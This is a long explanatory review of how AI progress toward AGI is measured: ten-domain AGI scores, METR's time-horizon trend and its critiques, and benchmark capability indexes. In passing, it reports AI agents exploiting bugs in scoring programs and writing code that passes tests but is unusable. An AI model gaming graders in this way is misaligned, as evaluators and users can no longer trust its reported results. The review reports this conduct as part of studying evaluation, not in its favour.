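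The paper describes the tasks, and graders use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a model can do them. No automatic test produces the total. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise graders to rephrase questions in case the model has memorised the answers. They accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

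Graders therefore compare AI systems with their own idea of a "well-educated adult" rather than with people who took the same tests. Burnell and colleagues list this paper among efforts that "lack robust comparisons to human performance".

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Twelve of those points were for processing images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do as Hendrycks and colleagues tested it: 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for working memory that involves images or sounds. Much of the rise came from connecting new kinds of input and output to the model, which made it more general but can happen only once.

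In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Grading by hand lets people switch to new tests as old ones become too easy, but the scale can show progress after GPT-5 only if someone grades newer models.

### What an average hides

GPT-5 scored 57% although it could not store any new long-term memories. The score is a total, so 10 points in mathematics can make up for 10 missing points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this assumption compensability and objects that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so being excellent at one doesn't make up for lacking the other.

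Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down much further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

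The table shows the three means for a hypothetical system that scores 60 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth, and how they change when its developers add 10 points in one domain.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 60, one at 5 | 54.5 | 46.8 | 28.6 |
| Weak domain improves from 5 to 15 | 55.5 | 52.2 | 46.2 |
| One strong domain improves from 60 to 70 | 55.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 |

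The arithmetic mean rises by one point whether the developers fix the weakness or improve a strength, but the harmonic mean rises by almost 18 points in the first case and by almost nothing in the second. A company that wanted a higher score would therefore work on different things depending on which mean it used.

Fourati doesn't choose one value of p, and instead averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (Fourati lists GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.)

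These figures depend heavily on the zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth, an arbitrary choice that affects the result. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in long-term memory storage instead of 0%, its ordinary average would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, but its coherence score would have risen from 24% to about 36%. Nobody grades these abilities precisely enough to tell 0% from 1%, so we can infer little from the 24% except that one domain was at or near zero.

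Fourati also argues that the lower figure, 24%, agrees better with other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by April 2026. To match that, its coherence score would also have had to be roughly 85%, which would mean it had overcome nearly all of GPT-5's weaknesses, including its lack of long-term memory.

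Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded the main objection, that the total "could be misleading". They wrote that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile, as DeepMind does. They also call equal weights one of many reasonable choices. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's score to 52%, while doubling the weights of mathematics and of reading and writing would raise it to 64%.

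Most people who quote the work nevertheless quote only the total, which is short and seems to show how far away AGI is.

### Whether 57% is more than halfway

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) described GPT-5 as roughly "halfway to AGI". Khoja co-wrote the ten-domain definition, but the article gives his own opinions. It sorts the missing abilities by the kind of progress they need: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough like the one behind the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the pretrained transformer, the design behind modern language models.

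Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary work to close every gap except long-term memory storage. On MindCube, a test of remembering one's position in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. On a set of spatial reasoning tasks, scores rose from 43.8% to 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. The evidence was weaker for intuitive physics, where the best models could barely tell plausible videos from impossible ones, but Khoja and Hiscott thought general progress would probably help with that too.

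By their analysis, 33 of GPT-5's 43 missing points needed only ordinary work and the other 10 needed a breakthrough, so the points are not equally difficult. Those 10 could take longer than the other 33, or a single breakthrough could provide them all within months.

AI research began in the 1950s, so it took almost seventy years to reach GPT-4's score of 27%, and then 29 months to reach GPT-5's 57%. That score therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the time has passed. Extending the line from GPT-4 through GPT-5 gives a score of 95% in about September 2028. Khoja similarly forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

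Two scores are very little evidence for a straight line, especially when 12 of the 30 points between them came from adding sight and hearing. A model that can't store long-term memories can score at most 90%, so reaching 95% requires at least half of the points for memory storage, where neither model had scored any. The main uncertainty in Khoja's forecast is when models will gain this ability, which the straight line doesn't account for.

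It is also unclear what would count as a breakthrough in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long inputs and web search as "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover for a weakness. They think real long-term memory may need a part of the model that keeps changing with experience. Burnell and colleagues say only the result matters, not the mechanism, and would test a system together with its tools. A model that keeps good notes in files might therefore pass DeepMind's memory tasks but get few points from a strict grader on the ten-domain scale.

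### Whether human abilities are the right list

The two lists each have ten items but overlap only partly. GPT-5 earned 20 of its 57 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, neither of which is a separate faculty in DeepMind's framework. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total points, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it also depends on hardware and networks. They also treat social cognition as its own faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains, including 2 points for understanding other people's beliefs.

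The theory behind the ten domains explains how people differ from one another. An ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree barely affects differences in test scores, so the theory can miss it, even though an AI might lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by including simple common-sense questions, but the list may still omit other abilities that people take for granted.

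AI systems also have abilities that people don't. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving distances with lasers and generating images directly, and they expect later versions of their list to need new entries. They also think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI. They say researchers still need to find out how strongly a low score on each faculty predicts failure at real work.

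In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) object more broadly that human level is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". People differ enormously, and what intelligence tests measure has always depended partly on what schools, employers and governments wanted to know. Tests also usually set clear problems, while much human competence lies in coping with conflicting goals and incomplete information. The scores are still useful, but a high score on clear problems is weaker evidence of competence on unclear ones.

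Scores on different scales can't be converted into one another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the DeepMind levels, the ten-domain score and the ARC-AGI puzzles measure three different quantities. The levels measure breadth and depth of performance, the ten-domain score compares a system with a human profile, and the puzzles test how efficiently a system learns something new. GPT-5's ten-domain score of 57% therefore doesn't show where it falls among DeepMind's levels.

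### What 100% would mark

A score of 100% would be harder to reach than the definition's reference to a well-educated adult suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a person who has mastered every tested ability. Many well-educated adults are bad at mathematics or can't keep a rhythm, so they would score below 100%.

In other ways, a score of 100% would leave a lot out, because it excludes physical skills and covers what educated people commonly know rather than professional expertise. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd names original research and running a company as especially important skills at which AI was still weaker than human experts. Most educated adults can't do these things, so a system could reach 100% without being able to do them.

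Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that a score of 100% would have any particular effect, and they say their score does not directly predict automation. They also define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can design and produce a pandemic virus, AI that can do all AI research without people, and AI that makes human labour economically obsolete. A government worried about pandemics would learn more from a test of biological skills than from the AGI score, since a model could be dangerous at 70% or harmless at 100%.

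This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that no level of general ability brings sudden effects. The score is more useful for finding weaknesses. If a model scores zero for long-term memory, researchers know what to work on and users know what the model can't do, whether or not reaching 100% ever matters.

### Grading beyond the human level

Both human-based scales have a maximum, so they can't measure progress beyond it. A system that outperforms everyone is at DeepMind's Level 5, and so is a system a thousand times better. The ten-domain score stops at 100%.

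*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, looks for a way to describe AI beyond AGI. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that doesn't depend on people. The Legg–Hutter score is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on simpler ones. If the shortest program that describes a task is K bits long, the task's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. An idealised agent called AIXI reaches the scale's theoretical maximum.

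The Legg–Hutter scale is continuous, so AGI and ASI are regions on it, and Genewein and colleagues see no need to fix exact boundaries. But no computer can run AIXI, and nobody can test a real system on every computable task. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. It supports the idea that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level, but it doesn't measure where a particular model stands.

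They define ASI by returning to a comparison with humans, but the human level keeps rising as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer.

Genewein and colleagues therefore define ASI by comparison with human experts who have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts, well coordinated and working on a single problem for ten years. A group of that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also be faster than the group, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

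They considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people may be able to contribute something long after AI has overtaken them. They also thought it would mislead readers into thinking that people no longer mattered, when an ASI would still need people to decide which results were useful.

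Limiting the experts to 2010 tools keeps the standard fixed, but nobody can run the comparison, which would require 30,000 experts to work for ten years without anything invented since 2010. The closest real substitute is a problem that an entire field has already failed to solve. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which Genewein and colleagues cite, is a result of this kind, but in a single field. An ASI would have to do as much in virtually all fields, including those where no proof can show that the answer is right.

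## METR's time horizon: measuring by task length

METR's time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of human working time. METR built the scale from many comparisons of an AI with one programmer on one task. Each comparison may take an afternoon, whereas comparing an AI with 30,000 experts would take ten years. The scale has no natural top because tasks can always get longer. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the measure "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

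### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A more typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault.

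METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

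Next, METR connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools and runs it on each task six times. Earlier measurements used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

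Here t is the length of a task in human working time, and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing it. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance is one half. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 to 20 minutes is the same size step as going from 10 to 20 hours.

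The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take them much less than two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

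### The trend since 2019

METR published its first results in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

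Growth has been faster since then. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR released a new version of the measure, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With this version, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

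| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last estimate is much less certain than the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12 times the lower end, a difference of more than a year of progress at the current pace. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess the human times for many of them.

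Saturation causes most of this trouble. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and the best models now fail very few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

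The next models were even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. It judged the model roughly on trend, based partly on evidence Anthropic had shared. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR's November summary (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a different kind of task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

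METR then extended the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

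A widely quoted pair of time horizons for GPT-6 Astra is doubtful. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (September 2026) gave the model a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. But 12 hours is METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out seven months before Astra. It would also be surprisingly short for Astra, since METR had already been unable to find the limits of Mythos 5 with its hardest tasks in June. The figures may belong to the older model and are unconfirmed for Astra.

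### Why 50%?

Whichever model the two numbers describe, the time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 12-hour horizon at 50% success is about ten times the 70-minute horizon at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its slope, a developer whose model completes 12-hour tasks half the time would wait about 13 months for one that completes them 80% of the time.

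The same calculation is more reliable with METR's results for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Together with the 50% horizon, this makes β about 0.56, and the formula then gives the horizon at any other success rate.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | When a model on the trend reaches 2 hours 17 minutes at this rate |
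|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 10 months before GPT-5 |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | With GPT-5 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 10 months after GPT-5 |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 16 months after |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 33 months after |

The dates assume that the time horizon doubles every four months. Only the 50% and 80% horizons come from METR. The others are extrapolated from the curve, and the extrapolation is especially long for the 99% row.

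GPT-5's horizon therefore ranges from half a minute to half a day, depending on the success rate required. Nothing special happens to a model at a 50% success rate. A programmer who can check code in a minute may be happy with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, while a bank that lets an agent change its payment system unsupervised might need far more than 99%.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed 2% of correct answers, a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. In that case, requiring more reliability delays every date by the same amount but doesn't change the growth rate. However, the gap between the 50% and 80%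 horizons is 3.4 doublings in Huxiu's figures, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5. If newer models' curves really are flatter, their reliability is improving more slowly than the 50% trend suggests.

### Naming a horizon to get a date

METR's trend does not define a milestone, so forecasters must choose a time horizon to treat as one. In its 2025 paper, METR chose a month of human work and extrapolated that AI would be able to automate many software tasks of that length within five years. In its summary of the paper, METR more cautiously forecast that AI would be able to handle tasks of "days or weeks" in under a decade.

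The table starts from Opus 4.6, with 12 hours in February 2026, and counts a work-month as 167 hours and a work-year as 2,000.

| Horizon at 50% success | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week | 1.7 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| One work-month | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One work-year | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
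| Three work-years | 9.0 | February 2029 | April 2031 |

Setting the task length at three work-years instead of one work-month makes the forecast date 21 months later at the faster rate and three years later at the slower one. Requiring 80% success adds another 10 to 13 months at the faster rate. Starting from either end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, instead of from 12 hours, puts the date for a work-month anywhere between July 2026 and October 2027.

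More data from METR would narrow the uncertainty about the starting point and the growth rate, but it wouldn't determine which row corresponds to AGI. That is a judgement about jobs, and forecasters revise it, as Kokotajlo did for the Automated Coder after Opus 4.6 came out.

Some forecasters don't say how long a time horizon AGI would require. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about version 1.1, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and says this suggests a median of three years to AGI. At that rate, the 5-hour horizon of Opus 4.5 would grow a thousandfold in three years, to about two and a half work-years. But the post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so the horizon it implies for AGI must be shorter.

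A trend is useful even to people who disagree about the endpoint, because they can check it long before any milestone arrives. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and he revised his AGI timeline accordingly. A reader of tdo's post thought GPT-5's 80% horizon was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in AI 2027, which reached four hours by the end of 2025.

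Treating a particular time horizon as a yes-or-no milestone brings back the difficulty of deciding whether it has been reached. Sarma and colleagues advise that once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, governments should revise plans that assume long timelines. In April 2026, METR published early results from the MirrorCode benchmark under a title saying that AI "can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". One task was to rebuild a 16,000-line program. Two months later, METR thought that Mythos 5, a newer model, probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects. A government could conclude from the first report that the condition had been met, and from the second that it hadn't.

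### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Critics have complained since the first version that there are too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered lengths of one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. METR had made the topics public, so a company that trained its models on similar problems could lengthen their measured horizons, even by accident, without making them much better at other work.

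*How to game the METR plot* also argues that the logistic formula almost guarantees exponential growth. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly over 12 doublings in length, from 15 seconds to 17 hours. Each time a model solves another twelfth of them, its horizon doubles, so a steady rise in the percentage of tasks solved becomes an exponential rise in the horizon. This is a fair warning against treating the shape of the curve as a discovery about AI. But the score was not guaranteed to rise steadily, and task length is a more meaningful measure than a percentage of how much work an AI can take over.

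METR has more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31. That is still a small sample, particularly if several of the tasks need the same skill. METR uses a small set of tasks to adjust the tools around each model and measures the horizon on a separate, larger set, so that the adjustments don't inflate the result.

The human times are also uncertain. METR says it probably overestimates how long an expert would need, because the people it hires have never seen the project, and it compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace two hours of that person's work.

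Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished, the true time for a task is longer than METR's average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November and found that including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress.

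The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all the horizons too long by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the trend, and has asked METR for the data to check.

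### Tidy tasks and real work

METR needs results that a program can score, but much real work doesn't produce them. In August 2025, it reported that agents often wrote code that passed the automatic tests but wasn't ready to use because its quality, formatting or test coverage was poor. A month earlier, it had published a controlled experiment in which experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they used AI tools. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. It cites the unfinished code and an earlier finding that agents did worse on messier tasks, and notes that its own tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

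The November update tested this directly with tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AGI is not a milestone", welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, so models may improve faster at the tasks METR finds easiest to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same reason for doubting that the recent acceleration extends to every kind of work.

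Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests that their 50% horizon for this work was roughly three hours in October, well below the 12 hours METR had estimated for an older model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

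A constant gap would have a limited effect on forecasts. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, they would reach any given length about 20 months later, assuming they double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon rising much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. But four months is a short period for judging a trend. The extrapolated horizons were also converted from scores on another index, so part of the gap may be conversion error.

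METR has tried to answer the narrower objection that its time horizon measures only software work. In July 2025, it estimated horizons from nine other benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. These horizons generally grew at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling, though some of the data were less reliable than the software data. The lengths of the horizons differed widely between benchmarks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

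The length of the horizon in each field matters for any milestone that includes many kinds of work. Suppose AI's horizon in one field is a hundred times shorter than in software. If both horizons doubled every four months, that field would be 27 months behind software, and if they doubled every seven months, it would be almost four years behind. A forecaster who uses METR's chart to predict when AGI will arrive therefore assumes either that software matters most or that the other fields will catch up quickly.

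### Whether the scale stays the same

Forecasters who extend the trend treat every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the curve was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time, as METR assumes.

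It was therefore much easier for AI to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably looked more impressive than it was. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it.

The scale also changed when METR replaced version 1.0 with 1.1. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and found that most of the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. It left out the others because they were no longer available, were far behind the best models of their time, or needed too many changes to the software around them. METR had also moved to a different system for running the tests. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had affected the measurements.

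*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit using evidence up to 12 August, compared the two versions using seven models with a horizon in both. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that version 1.1 had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The fitted slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Five doublings on the old scale therefore correspond to about six on the new one, which makes the doubling time about 17% shorter for the same progress.

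This is compatible with METR's finding that most estimates stayed within their old intervals. Those intervals are wide enough to allow small, opposite shifts for weak and strong models that change the slope of the trend. A forecaster who combined version 1.0 horizons for older models with version 1.1 horizons for recent ones could mistake some of the change in slope for faster progress.

Seven models are too few to say how large the effect is. Five old doublings correspond to 5.1 new ones at the low end of the interval and almost seven at the high end. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.13 to 1.28. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 shared models to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%.

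### How much of the evidence comes from METR

In the same audit, Costa catalogued the public data on AI progress after finding that it couldn't support the planned forecast of AI milestones without strong assumptions. METR's time horizons made up 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Only seven of the catalogue's 62 AI systems had both a horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, so forecasters have very little data on how the two are related.

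Costa doesn't blame METR, and says its openness about errors and limitations made the audit possible. But the 52 results share tasks, human times and a statistical model, so they are not independent confirmations. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results are wrong in the same way, and no second long-running programme overlaps with METR's enough to reveal the error.

The audit is a preprint by one author, who chose the systems to suit the original forecasting project and describes them as a sample, not a census. The 73% share applies only to that sample, and some of it seems to come from how Costa counted. The catalogue has METR horizons for 26 systems at both 50% and 80% success, which makes 52 results. Both horizons for a system come from the same curve, and counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 results, or 58%. The catalogue also has no METR horizons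 for open-weight models, which anyone can download, although METR had measured several, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

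## Capability indexes, perplexity and proposed limits on AI

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, so it relies less on one organisation's tasks than METR's time horizon does. The number has no maximum and no built-in milestone. However, in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing graded measures as a basis for limits on AI development, and such limits would require setting a threshold.

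### How an index joins easy and hard tests

No single benchmark can distinguish between language models across their whole history. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both answer nearly everything correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) links such tests through models scored on more than one. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excludes any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

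Their method assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, close to 0% if its capability is much lower, and close to 100% if it is much higher. A computer finds the values of all three that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time must come from the scores.

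For a small example, take two benchmarks, Easy and Hard. Giving Easy a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 fixes the scale.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| First shared model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Second shared model | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| New model | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The Easy scores give the first three models capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, since σ(1) is 73%, σ(2) is 88% and σ(3) is 95%. The Hard scores of the two models that took both tests then fit a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. The new model scored 73% on Hard, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. It is three units ahead of the old model, even though the two models took no test in common.

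One shared model would not be enough to link the two tests. The first shared model's 27% on Hard fits a difficulty of 3 with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2.5 with a slope of 2 equally well, but the second pair would put the new model's capability at 3 instead of 4. The link is also sensitive to small score changes near the top of a test. If the second shared model had scored 97% on Easy instead of 95%, its estimated capability would be about half a unit higher, whereas going from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them yet.

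### What the units mean

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and they suggest using familiar differences as units. For example, the small reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

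Ho and colleagues also convert capability into a time horizon with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). The formula gives about three hours for GPT-5, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured. It fits the models in METR's data fairly well, but that doesn't show that it holds for much stronger models.

A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Replacing every capability C with e^C would keep the ranking but turn steady progress into accelerating progress. The S-curve rules this out by defining steps as equal when they multiply the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. This convention is sensible, but two equal steps could still differ greatly in how much they change what people can do with a model.

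Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies the method to newer data and rescales the results to larger numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 154 (interval 151.5 to 158.4). Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives recent scores from that version of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, 177.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and GPT-6.2 Astra in its public one, which may explain part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra.

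### Acceleration and cheaper training

In the data of Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A line with one bend fits the data better than a straight line. The rate was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95x acceleration.

Epoch AI's later article, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

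The method can also find an acceleration where there is none. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on how noisy the data were. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, which makes a false positive less likely here.

The same scores give an estimate of how quickly training is getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues write capability as

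C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models from one family share a training recipe, so comparing small and large ones gives k, the effect of computing power alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from computing power alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as many operations.

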